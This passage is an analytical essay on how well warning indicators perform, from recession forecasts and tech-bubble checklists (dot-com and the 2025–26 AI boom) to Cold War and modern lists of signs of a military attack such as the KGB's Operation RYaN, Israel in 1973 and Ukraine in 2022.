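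- It gave 25% for late 1990, when there was also a recession, which favours the model by 1.8 to 1.
- Their table implies about 76% for the spring of 2024, when there was no recession. That favours the benchmark by about 3.6 to 1.

The yield curve's failure in 2024 counts against it twice as much as its success in 1990 counts in its favor, but less than its success in 1982 does. Bloomberg's forecast put the probability of a recession at 100%. Unless that figure was rounded, the penalty for the error is infinite, and no number of earlier successes could make up for it. The false alarm from the Leading Economic Index adds little to the evidence against the yield curve, because the index includes the curve and covers the same period.

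A model can also keep giving a high probability of recession after a failed forecast. Liberty Street Economics describes one that adds recent changes in the three-month rate to the yield curve. In late 2023 it put the chance of a recession within a year at 83%, and in April 2025 the estimate was still 75%. No recession had started by April 2026. The researchers reshuffled past data to estimate the uncertainty in the second forecast, and got a range of only 67% to 82%. That method shows how much the estimate depends on the particular history in the data, but not whether the link between interest rates and recessions has since weakened.

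## Warnings of technology busts, from the dot-com crash to the AI boom

No official body decides whether a boom in technology shares was a bubble, as the NBER's committee does for recessions. Most people use the word for a steep rise in prices that ends in a collapse, so a warning can be scored only if it specifies how far prices must fall and by when. The best-known warnings before the dot-com crash of 2000 specified neither, and nor do most of the checklists published for the AI boom.

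### Warnings before the dot-com crash

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave the most famous warning on 5 December 1996, when he asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. The Yale economist Robert Shiller had raised similar concerns with the Federal Reserve two days earlier. The Nasdaq index, which includes most American technology companies, was then at about 1,300. It peaked above 5,000 in March 2000 and fell to about 1,100 by October 2002.

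Whether the two men were right depends on how much time is allowed for a crash. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, allow only two years, so a crash in 2000 does not vindicate a warning made in 1996. By that rule both warnings were false alarms. Over six years, an investor who sold technology shares on the day of Greenspan's speech avoided a loss, but one who sold the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, did not, because that index stayed above its December 1996 level throughout the crash.

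*Burning Up* (Willoughby, 2000), published in the financial weekly Barron's, ranked 207 internet companies by how soon they would run out of cash. The research firm Pegasus took each company's cash at the end of 1999 and assumed that revenue and expenses would continue at the previous quarter's rate. On that basis, at least 51 companies would run out within 12 months. Willoughby expected many of them to fail to raise more money and to close or sell out to stronger rivals.

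| Company | Rank (1 = first to run out) | Cash left | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Network Services | 1 | Almost none | Raised $15 million, closed in April 2001 |
| CDNow | 2 | Under 1 month | Bertelsmann bought it in 2000 |
| Peapod | 4 | Under 1 month | The Dutch grocer Ahold took control in 2000 |
| drkoop.com | 7 | 3 months | Found new investors, went bankrupt in December 2001 |
| Egghead.com | 17 | 4 months | Went bankrupt in August 2001 |
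| FTD.com | 27 | 6 months | Survived |
| Amazon | 45 | 10 months | Survived |
| eToys | 49 | 11 months | Went bankrupt in March 2001 |
| Webvan | 165 | Over 12 months | Went bankrupt in July 2001 |
| Exodus Communications | 181 | Over 12 months | Went bankrupt in September 2001 |
| PSINet | 204 | Over 12 months | Went bankrupt in mid-2001 |

Of the eight companies in the table that Pegasus expected to run out of cash within a year, three failed or lost their independence within the year, three failed later and two survived. This is a respectable result for a simple method, but Willoughby chose to discuss most of these companies, and a proper hit rate would have to include all 207. The ranking was less useful for companies it rated as safer. It placed PSINet almost at the safest end of the list, yet PSINet went bankrupt before drkoop.com did. PSINet had plenty of cash but also billions of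 dollars of debt, which the method ignored.

Amazon's place on the list shows the other weakness. The figures were nearly three months old, and Amazon had since raised $690 million by selling bonds, enough to last 21 months by Willoughby's estimate. It then cut its costs, and when Pegasus repeated the exercise three months later, Amazon had moved from 45th to 147th. Internet News' *Gloomy Internet Study Still Attracting Attention* (2000) reports that on the day the study appeared, several companies put out press releases disputing it.

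The list may also have changed the outcomes it was meant to predict. *Up In Smoke* (Willoughby, 2000) quotes the finance chief of Netzee, a firm that served banks, who said the first article had caused "untold nightmares". The founder of the online grocer Streamline.com received at least nine financing offers within days from firms that had apparently used the list to find targets, though he thought the terms ridiculous. Companies also burned 24% less cash in the first quarter of 2000 than in the quarter before, so the assumption that spending would stay constant was already out of date.

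The article came late as a warning about share prices. The Nasdaq had peaked ten days earlier, and CDNow's shares were already down 80% from their high. But prices still had much further to fall. Business-to-business internet companies were still popular with investors, and Willoughby told readers not to bet on their shares lasting another five years. By June that sector had collapsed as well, and internet companies as a group had lost half their market value.

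### How often booms end in crashes

Stories about the dot-com crash leave out booms that kept going. Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate in economics, has long argued that nobody has found a systematic way to identify bubbles in advance. Greenwood and colleagues tested this claim by collecting every case since 1928 in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the overall market by 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the following two years.

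Greenwood and colleagues found 40 such run-ups, of which 21 crashed and 19 did not. In one that did not, health care shares doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for three more years. They repeated the count for other thresholds, and for shares outside the United States from 1987 to 2012.

| Rise over two years | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Foreign run-ups | Share that crashed |
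|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Base rate, any two years | | 14% | | 24% |

A doubling therefore multiplies the odds of a crash by almost seven in the American data and by about three abroad. By comparison, the BIS credit gap multiplies the odds of a banking crisis by about four in-sample. But the American figure rests on few separate events, because the 21 crashes, five of them in 1999–2000, fall into about eight waves.

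Betting against these industries was not profitable, even though they had a 53% chance of crashing. Their average return over the next two years was zero, about the same as the market's. On average, those that did crash kept rising for six more months and gained another 30% before they peaked.

Greenwood and colleagues then looked for features that separated the two groups at the moment of doubling. The table gives the averages for six of them. The last two columns give the t-statistic, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. Researchers usually treat a value above 2 as significant.

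| Feature | Crashed (US) | Did not crash (US) | t, US | t, abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (points gained in the second year) | 123 | 91 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Change in volatility rank over the past year | +0.09 | −0.03 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Extra gains among the youngest firms | +5 points | −2 points | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Share of firms issuing new stock | 34% | 22% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Whole market's price relative to ten years of earnings | 25 | 19 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
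| Trading volume rank | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.7 | 0.4 |

Trading volume, which many accounts of the dot-com boom emphasise, was as high in the booms that lasted as in those that crashed. Among the American booms, sales growth did not distinguish the two groups either. The price-to-earnings measure is Shiller's own, so his indicator has held up better than his 1996 warning.

With 11 features tested, some should look significant by luck. Greenwood and colleagues apply a standard correction that raises the t-statistic needed for significance from about 2 to 3.01. None of the American features in the table passes, although acceleration misses narrowly. Acceleration and the price-to-earnings measure pass easily abroad. The foreign results are encouraging but not a fully independent test, since many of the same booms, including the dot-com one, happened in several countries at once. Greenwood and colleagues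 also used a less strict correction and report that at least five features still predicted returns.

In *Bubble Investing* (2015), the Yale financial historian Goetzmann studied whole national stock markets and found that few booms were followed by crashes. The data cover 3,470 market-years since 1900, including markets that wars and revolutions closed. Share prices more than doubled within a single year 72 times. In the following year, six of those markets doubled again and three (Argentina, Austria and Poland) halved. Five years after the boom, 15% were at less than half their boom level, compared with 6% after an ordinary year, and 27% had at least doubled again. Among 460 overlapping three-year periods in which a market doubled, 10% had halved five years later.

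The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they define a crash differently. Suppose an industry doubles, rises by another 50% and then falls by 40%. Greenwood and colleagues would count this as a crash, but Goetzmann would not, because the industry is still at 90% of its level after doubling. National markets are also more diversified than single industries, so they move less.

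Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, extended the industry study to earlier and later years. They found 48 booms between 1926 and 2024, and 52 in separate data for 1871 to 1938, most of which predate the original sample. In both sets prices were flat on average after a boom, as Greenwood and colleagues had found. But Goetzmann and colleagues also found that a sharp boom raised the chance of a second boom as well as that of a crash, so it may show only that prices are likely to move a lot. Greenwood and colleagues had anticipated this explanation and found that run-ups still raised the odds of a crash among industries with similar volatility. Both studies find that a crash is more likely after a boom, which is enough for an official concerned only with that risk, but an investor also has to weigh the chance of a second boom.

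Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland approached the question through technologies instead of share prices. Their 2019 book *Bubbles and Crashes* compares 58 innovations and scores each from 0 to 8 on four factors:

- uncertainty about how the technology will make money
- "pure plays", meaning companies whose fortunes depend entirely on it
- novice investors
- a persuasive story about its future

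Their sample includes lasers, freon and FM radio, which became large businesses without a bubble, and aircraft and broadcast radio, which had one. Including both kinds makes the comparison fairer than most accounts of manias, although the scorers knew how each case had ended. In 2025 Goldfarb gave AI the full eight points. The score doesn't indicate when a crash would come, and one factor was debatable at the time because the companies spending the most on AI (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta) all had large profits from other businesses.

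### Checklists for the AI boom

Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst, launched a dashboard of five gauges in September 2025. The first, economic strain, tracks AI investment relative to GDP, and the second, industry strain, compares that investment with AI revenue. The others track how fast revenue is growing, how high share prices are relative to earnings, and how safely companies are financing the spending. Each gauge is green, amber or red. According to *AI isn't a bubble—but it's showing warning signs* (Nolan, 2025), zero or one red gauge means a boom, two mean caution, and three or more mean a bubble and imminent trouble.

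Azhar judged AI to be a boom at the launch. Only one gauge was red in November 2025, so the verdict had not changed. That gauge was industry strain, with AI revenue covering only about one-sixth of investment. It had turned red partly because Azhar stopped counting revenue forecast for the rest of 2025 and counted only the past 12 months. A list is harder to score if its author can redefine an indicator after publication, but this change went against Azhar's verdict, so it was probably not self-serving. In *Everyone’s looking for a bubble. No one sees the stampede*, published about five months after the launch, Azhar still rejected the idea of a bubble.

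*Is there an AI bubble?* (2025), published the same month by the Washington think tank Brookings, names six indicators to watch: the level of investment, how long data centres take to build, adoption, the price of AI products, competition and public trust. It sets no thresholds or deadline and does not conclude whether there is a bubble. For several indicators, it is unclear whether a rise would be a good or bad sign. Cheaper AI, for example, would reduce revenue per customer, which Brookings treats as a danger, but would also speed up adoption, which it treats as a protection.

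Ruchir Sharma, chair of Rockefeller International, uses four signs of a bubble: overvaluation, over-ownership, over-investment and over-leverage. *The four ‘O’s that shape a bubble* (Sharma, 2026) gives a threshold for overvaluation. In major bubbles since the 1970s, prices rose tenfold after inflation over 10 to 15 years (17% to 26% a year), and American technology shares had recently done the same. The threshold is based only on famous bubbles, with no count of assets that rose tenfold and did not crash, so it cannot show how often such a rise ends in a crash.

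Sharma was far more pessimistic than Azhar. Business Today's *'The most hated bubble in history'* (2025) reports that he saw all four signs in November 2025, when Azhar's dashboard showed a boom. His column, as quoted by The Felder Report, put the bubble at "an advanced stage". He thought it would probably keep growing while money stayed easy in the United States, according to Times Ascent's *Is AI A Bubble Or Not?* (2025), and that higher interest rates could burst it in 2026, according to Briefly's *AI boom has 4 bubble signs and could burst in 2026*.

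Two other assessments from January 2026 fell between those verdicts. Guo (2026), in *Are we in an AI bubble?*, asked Greenwood to apply his own clues to AI shares. He found them expensive, though less so than shares at the dot-com peak. He also found more volatility in parts of the market but little acceleration, and called it an "early bubble". Owen Lamont, an economist at the investment firm Acadian who has a list called the four horsemen, said it was "not yet" a bubble.

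### The AI boom by late 2026

Planned spending at Amazon, Microsoft and Google at least doubled between 2025 and 2026. Brookings listed plans for 2025 of $100 billion at Amazon, $80 billion at Microsoft and $75 billion at Google. The newsletter *Risk is a Privilege* gives plans for 2026 of $200 billion each at Amazon and Microsoft and at least $175 billion at Google's parent, Alphabet. West Coast Stat Views (2026) quotes the BIS's annual report, which expected the five largest operators to spend more than $1 trillion over the two years and warned that their commitments were outpacing earnings. If spending doubled, AI revenue also had to double to keep the ratio behind Azhar's red gauge at one-sixth.

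The news on revenue was mixed. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that companies were paying readily for AI coding tools but that many had since capped their spending or switched some work to cheaper Chinese models. In October, Google lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day after its search advertising grew more slowly than expected.

Share prices had kept rising long enough to support record stock sales. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public on 18 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, giving investors the very large pure-play AI company that had been missing when Goldfarb scored AI. Technology shares had already been falling for weeks, and the listing did not end the decline. On 20 November Fortune reported that Wall Street was split over whether the market had peaked.

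By then Lamont had changed his mind. *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he now saw all four horsemen and put the chance of a bubble at 70%. One of his main reasons was that well-informed investors were getting out of stocks. There is some statistical support for this, since new share issues were more common in the American run-ups that crashed. Other economists were less sure. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), Paul Krugman called himself surprisingly uncertain, while Jared Bernstein, a former White House economist, said AI was "probably a bubble".

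Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, reports the most confident figure. It comes from an index that economists at Cambridge and London Business School built by having a language model score 170 years of articles from The Economist. The index put the probability of a bubble at 97% in September 2026, compared with 94% before the dot-com crash. The researchers acknowledge that the press constantly gives false alarms, so they look for coverage far above its usual level. A larger problem is that a modern language model's training data includes accounts of the dot-com crash. Its scores for articles from 1999 may therefore favour the warnings that turned out to matter, using hindsight that readers at the time didn't have. The 97% is a real forecast, but the index's success on past bubbles is weak support for it.

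The Brookings indicators pointed in several directions:

- Construction was running into delays. Asianet Newsable (November 2026), in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, reports that planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceeded what their grids could support.
- Adoption was still rising, though gradually. A quarter of American businesses used AI, according to the Census Bureau figures in Fortune (December 2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.
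- Competition from cheaper models was putting pressure on prices, as Landymore's account shows.
- Public trust looked weak, with most American adults telling AP-NORC (October 2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, that the technology was moving too quickly.

A year before this adoption figure, *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, listed a possible peak in AI use among companies with more than 250 employees as a sign of trouble, alongside heavy borrowing and deals in which chip makers finance their own customers. Use across all businesses kept growing, so that sign was probably misleading, although the two figures cover different groups of companies.

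### Which verdicts could be proved wrong

| List | Most exact part | Deadline | First verdict | Latest verdict | Could it be proved wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwood's clues | 53% of doublings crashed | Two years | Early bubble, January 2026 | No later one | The crash rate could, "early bubble" could not |
| Azhar's gauges | Number of reds | "Imminent" at three reds | Boom, September 2025 | Not a bubble, early 2026 | Partly |
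| Brookings | None | None | None | None | No |
| Sharma's four signs | Tenfold price rise | 2026, if interest rates rose | Bubble, November 2025 | Bubble at an advanced stage | Only the claim about interest rates |
| Lamont's horsemen | A probability | None | Not yet, January 2026 | 70%, November 2026 | Yes, once somebody defines a bubble |
| Goldfarb and Kirsch | Score out of 8 | None | 8, in 2025 | No later one | No |

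Azhar's checklist is the most testable of the three main ones, because a crash with fewer than three red gauges would show that its rule had failed. Its weak point is the word "imminent", which sets no deadline after which an alarm would count as false. Sharma's claim about interest rates is also a real forecast, but it covers only one cause of a crash. If rates stayed low, his account would be consistent with either a growing bubble or one that burst for some other reason.

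By late 2026, Lamont's list was the only one whose verdict had changed from no alarm to alarm as the evidence changed, so his alarm is more informative than Sharma's, which was already on. Sharma warned about American markets in general in December 2024 (Ma, 2024, *‘The mother of all bubbles’ in the U.S. is sucking money away*). Two years later those markets had not fallen by 40%, so that warning was a false alarm by the standard of *Bubbles for Fama*.

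The same standard can settle the November 2025 disagreement, provided that somebody first picks an index of AI shares. If the index falls by 40% from a peak before November 2027, Sharma's alarm was right, and Azhar's dashboard missed the crash unless at least three gauges turned red first. If it does not, Azhar's verdict was right and Sharma has raised a second false alarm. Lamont's forecast of a 70% chance of a crash would run until November 2028. A crash would be five times as likely under that forecast as under the American base rate of 14%. If AI shares had already doubled in two years, however, the fair comparison would be 53%, and a crash would be only about 1.3 times as likely under Lamont's forecast.

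## Lists of signs of a military attack: Operation RYaN, 1973 and Ukraine

Unlike market crashes, surprise attacks are planned in secret, and the attacker may stage false preparations to confuse its opponent. Intelligence services therefore keep lists of activities that an attacker would find hard to conceal, such as moving troops. In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet secret service, compiled one of the longest lists of this kind to detect an American nuclear attack. No attack came, so any warning based on the list would have been a false alarm.

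### How Operation RYaN worked

RYaN is an acronym of the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". In May 1981, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told senior officers that their main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) dates the first instructions to KGB officers abroad to November 1981.

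In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent much more detailed orders. A missile fired from the United States would leave Soviet leaders about 20 minutes to react. The KGB calculated that the Pershing II missiles, which the United States was about to station in West Germany, could arrive in four to six minutes. Spies therefore had to spot the attack while the enemy was still preparing it. The KGB assumed that even a secret decision to attack would require meetings, messages and precautions that an observer could notice.

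The orders contained seven immediate tasks and thirteen for later. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe some of them in *Forecasting Nuclear War*. Officers had to find out where leaders would take shelter and how much blood the blood banks held. They also had to watch the people who would decide on a nuclear strike and the heads of churches and banks. For two of the tasks, they had to report at least once every two weeks.

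The operation was smaller than these orders suggest. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi, East Germany's security service, that only some officers abroad had such assignments. The KGB set up a special division for RYaN in July 1984. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, wrote in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984) that the KGB had set aside 300 posts for the work, 50 of them in the new division. Two people would be on duty at all times to monitor the signs.

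### The catalogue

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) divides the signs into five areas. The table gives examples, some from Miles's summary in *The War Scare That Wasn't*.

| Area | Examples of signs |
|---|---|
| Political | Former presidents arrive in Washington, the White House car park is unusually full, officials suddenly leave dinners and balls |
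| Military | Missile batteries move to their operating areas, troops lose their leave, transport aircraft fly large forces to Europe |
| Intelligence services | More Western agents enter the Soviet bloc, embassies destroy documents in bulk |
| Civil defence | Blood drives expand, officials inspect fallout shelters, museums close to move their exhibits |
| Economic | Banks move large assets to neutral countries, farmers slaughter livestock in large numbers |

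Hardly any of the signs had a threshold. An officer had to decide how many parked cars were unusual, or how many generals had to cancel a dinner before it counted as a warning. Schaefer and colleagues found no evidence that the KGB or the Stasi ranked the indicators, weighted them or decided how many had to appear before they meant war. The signals method for currency crises, by contrast, gave more weight to the more reliable indicators.

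By April 1986 the catalogue had 292 indicators. The Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) states that 226 of them, or 77%, were covered "to varying degree". "Covered" apparently means that the Stasi had some way of watching for an indicator, so the figure does not show how many had appeared. The Stasi could watch the motorways to West Berlin more easily than the political and military leadership, where coverage was poorest, and it had no reliable way of monitoring American strategic nuclear forces.

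The Stasi had first collected as many signs as possible, and planned to identify the "key indicators", those that pointed most clearly to an attack, later in 1986. Its proposed additions included both a reduction and an increase in transit traffic to West Berlin, and both the reinforcement of Western agents abroad and a halt to their work. One proposed sign was that Western intelligence services were keeping to their usual routine when events should have made them busier, so even normal behaviour could count as evidence of an attack.

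Long lists produce false alarms even if each sign is rarely misleading. Suppose each of the 226 covered indicators had a 1% chance of appearing for innocent reasons in a given month, independently of the others. About two would appear in an average month, and the chance of at least one would be 90%.

The KGB saw some of these problems. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of its foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the indicators needed revision and that a large number of Western measures could deceive observers. He wanted to keep only the signs that were indispensable to a surprise attack. This rule is sensible for a list used mainly for reassurance, because the absence of a necessary step shows that no attack is close, while its presence may mean very little. Shapkin also noted that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so many of the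 steps on the list might not be needed for an attack. He thought the best source of warning was the enemy's own documents, and that the indicators were for cases where spies could not get them.

### Reports that officers did not believe

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described RYaN as a vicious circle. Headquarters required officers to report alarming information even if they doubted it, and the reports then alarmed headquarters into demanding more. If officers send worrying reports because they have orders to, the reports are about as likely whether or not an attack is coming. Their likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so additional reports add little evidence of an attack.

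Other participants were also sceptical. Fischer cites a former officer in Washington who recalled that the work took an inordinate amount of time, and in his memoirs Markus Wolf called it a burdensome waste of time. Their recollections support Gordievsky's account of how officers felt but don't show how much the reports frightened anyone in Moscow.

The surviving monthly reports, which run from August 1986 to April 1989, are calm in tone. The KGB's summary for May 1988 called US and NATO activities "essentially of ordinary character" (KGB, 1988). *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (KGB, 1989), which covers the last month in the series, lists NATO exercises, a civil defence drill in Arizona and emergency instructions for staff at the American tax agency, under the same five headings as earlier reports. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, later described RYaN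 as window dressing, in which officers regularly reported that no country was about to bomb the Soviet Union.

By then the circle Gordievsky described had stopped, if it had ever worked as he said. The reports from 1983, when he thought the fear was greatest, would help show whether he was right, but none from that November has come to light.

### Whether the list brought war close in November 1983

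From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. In the script, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes. Staff used a new message format for nuclear orders. Earlier that autumn, related exercises had flown 16,000 American troops to Europe under radio silence.

Several of these activities match signs in the KGB's catalogue. The matches are weaker evidence than they look, because the catalogue dates from 1984 and may include lessons from the exercise itself. But the orders of February 1983 had already warned that an attack would probably come under the guise of manoeuvres. In 1968 the Soviet Union had itself used Warsaw Pact exercises as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia.

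Gordievsky claimed that on 8 or 9 November headquarters sent urgent telegrams to its stations in Western Europe, reporting an alert at American bases and suggesting that the countdown to a nuclear strike might have begun. The National Security Archive adds evidence that Soviet commanders were worried. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his units went on combat alert and received news of the exercise every six or eight hours. Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, wrote in the newspaper Pravda on 19 November that NATO exercises were becoming harder to distinguish from a real deployment. In 1990 a board that advised the American president on intelligence concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

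Miles disagrees, mainly on the basis of East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet sources.

- RYaN was still largely a research project, and barely a month before the exercise Kryuchkov said that the central decisions about it had yet to be made.
- East German officers knew the outline of the exercise in advance and considered it routine. The Stasi's spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, saw no sign of preparations for war.
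- Soviet forces ended their alert on 9 November, the day the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons. If their commanders had feared a disguised attack, that was the worst moment to stand down.
- The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, dealt with domestic matters at its next meeting.
- Nobody has found the telegrams that Gordievsky described.

The Politburo's silence is the least persuasive of these points, because Andropov, who now led the country, was seriously ill and governing from his bed. Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards recalled no emergency visits. The end of the alert and the reports from inside NATO are harder to dismiss. Ustinov's article is weak evidence of fear, since he had good reason to make NATO look dangerous just before the American missiles arrived. A confidential Soviet military journal repeated his warning in February 1984, which is somewhat better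 evidence.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The National Security Archive concedes that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch, and Miles accepts that some missile units raised their readiness. Soviet leaders were probably afraid of what the United States might do over the following years, and some commanders were nervous that week. The claim that RYaN's signs turned this into a fear of immediate attack still depends on Gordievsky. Fischer argued in 1997 that the fear was genuine, but he has since admitted that the tone of the KGB telegrams and of Gordievsky's accounts impressed him too much.

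In an official estimate of May 1984, American analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not expect war, since Soviet forces as a whole had not prepared for one. Three months later, Shapkin recommended the same kind of reasoning to the East Germans.

### How Western lists were built

American agencies began compiling lists of signs of a military attack in the late 1940s. The best account of the method is by Cynthia Grabo, who spent most of her career on the staff that prepared warnings for the US government. She wrote a classified handbook in the early 1970s, and a shortened version appeared in 2002 as *Anticipating Surprise*.

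According to Grabo, analysts drew their indicators from logic and long military experience, from knowledge of a particular country's doctrine, and from how that country had behaved in a recent war or crisis. Logic and experience suggested, for example, watching for movements of fuel and ammunition, which any army has to make before it fights. Grabo distinguished an *indicator*, a step that an enemy might be expected to take, from an *indication*, evidence that the enemy was taking it. She saw the list as a research tool and considered the meaning of the evidence more important than the number of indicators observed.

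The KGB's method was similar, but it had little relevant recent American behaviour to learn from. Schaefer and colleagues suggest that it relied instead on the German invasion of 1941 and on how the Soviet bloc itself would prepare for war. This would explain why its list of signs included the slaughter of cattle, which makes sense before a long war but not before a missile strike lasting half an hour.

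Missiles weakened Western lists too. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–61* (1961) forecast that dependable military indicators would become fewer and harder to observe as missiles replaced slower weapons. The analysts expected better intelligence techniques to do no more than make up for the loss, but they still thought physical preparations could give some warning.

Exercises and bluffs can also produce signs of an attack. An army rehearsing an attack calls up reservists, moves tanks and tests its communications, just as it would before a real one. A government that is bluffing has to make its threat visible, so it may produce more signs than one that hopes to surprise its enemy. A troop build-up can therefore have a hit rate near 100% and still be a poor warning sign. Grabo recommended looking for steps that went beyond what a rehearsal required, particularly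 in supplies and transport. Such steps are more useful signs because they are expensive and serve little purpose unless somebody intends to fight.

### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on the afternoon of 6 October 1973. Israeli intelligence had seen most of the signs an analyst would list. Egypt had called up reserves and brought bridging equipment to the Suez Canal, and Syria had moved tanks and air defence missiles towards the Golan Heights. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan warned Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were in position to attack. On 4 and 5 October the Soviet Union flew the families of its advisers out of both countries.

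Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, nevertheless considered war very unlikely. He and his analysts relied on a theory that became known as the Concept. It held that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The theory was reasonable at first because it rested on good information about Egyptian thinking. But in October 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided to go to war without the weapons. The analysts kept treating the Concept as settled and interpreted new evidence to fit it. They took the Egyptian build-up for an annual exercise and thought Syria was building up its forces because it feared an Israeli attack.

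The previous alarm had strengthened Zeira's position. In the spring of 1973 Egypt had made similar preparations, and a well-placed spy had warned of war in May. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered costly precautions. Zeira thought war unlikely then too, and was right. According to Sadat's autobiography, Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, complained that Sadat had made him mobilise twice that year, at a cost of ten million dollars each time. Other estimates are higher. People concluded from the episode that Zeira could tell a real threat from a false one, and this probably mattered more than the money. One correct forecast was weak evidence of that ability, especially since peace was the usual outcome.

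Egypt also deliberately made its warning signs less informative by calling up and releasing reservists more than twenty times in 1973. If each call-up had counted as an alarm, fewer than one in twenty would have been right. Two days before the attack, Egypt announced that it was sending some reservists home.

At least one Israeli analyst read the signs correctly. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence lieutenant, wrote on 1 and 3 October that the Egyptian exercise was cover for a real attack, but his superior did not pass the reports on. A warning from Ashraf Marwan, an Israeli source and the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser, finally changed the government's mind. On the night before the war, he told the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service that the attack would come the next day. Israel began a large call-up on the morning of 6 October, hours before the first shots.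 Marwan had also given the false warning in the spring.

American analysts did no better. According to the CIA's own review that December, the committee responsible for warnings met in Washington after the fighting had begun and found no hard evidence of a major coordinated offensive.

### Ukraine in 2021 and 2022

Russia massed troops near Ukraine twice within a year. The first build-up began in the spring of 2021, and the American military command in Europe raised its watch level to "potential imminent crisis". Russia then announced that its exercises were over, and no invasion followed.

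| | Spring 2021 | Winter 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Forces near Ukraine | Over 100,000 | Up to 190,000, including separatist forces |
| Russia's explanation | Exercises | Exercises, some of them in Belarus |
| Political demands | No formal ultimatum | Draft treaties in December limiting NATO |
| Announced withdrawal | 22 April, partly carried out | 15 February, not carried out |
| Public American position | Concern, but no claim that Russia had decided to invade | Russia could attack "any day", then that it had decided to |
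| Outcome | No invasion | Invasion on 24 February 2022 |

The first build-up counts as a false alarm if the warning period is three months but as a hit if it is a year, because Russia invaded less than eleven months later. Russia had also left much of its heavy equipment near Ukraine in 2021, which made the second build-up easier. Even so, an official who evacuated an embassy in April 2021 would have acted ten months too early.

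During the second build-up, the United States and Britain published an unusual amount of what they knew. In December 2021 the Washington Post reported an American assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. In January Britain named a politician who it said Moscow was considering to lead a puppet government in Kyiv. On 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. The exact timing was less certain. Press reports based on American briefings had pointed to 16 February, but Russia did not invade that day.

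Other governments saw the same troops and reached a different conclusion. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that the Americans had been right, and that French services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. President Zelensky publicly played down the danger in January 2022, and later explained that panic would have cost Ukraine's economy about $7 billion a month.

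The French judgment resembles the Israeli Concept of 1973. In both cases analysts worked out what a sensible leader would do and expected the enemy to do it. The French were right about how much the war would harm Russia, but Putin evidently expected a quick victory, as did many American officials. Analysts could infer little about his decision from the likely harm unless they also knew how much harm he expected.

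The Americans and British apparently had better information about this. The Washington Post's reconstruction describes intercepted communications and human sources as well as satellite images. As in Israel's case, access to the attacker's plans was more useful than a longer list of visible signs.

Some visible signs were still better than others. In late January Reuters reported that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine, which a Ukrainian minister denied. Blood keeps for only a few weeks, and an exercise needs little of it. The KGB had put blood on its list in 1983, asking officers to check stocks in Western blood banks. The sign was probably more useful in 2022 because it concerned blood moving towards a particular army, while a city's blood bank can fill up after an ordinary donor campaign.

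### What studies of indicator lists have found

Intelligence agencies widely recommend indicator lists but have seldom tested them. The CIA's *Tradecraft Primer* of 2009 includes "indicators or signposts of change" among its standard techniques. It advises analysts to write down in advance what they would expect to see under each possible outcome and to review the list regularly. Randolph Pherson, a former CIA officer, later refined the technique by having analysts rate how likely each sign would be under every scenario and drop those that are equally likely under all of them. This is an informal version of the likelihood ratio. It would have removed most of the signs on the KGB's list, but it still depends on analysts rating the signs correctly.

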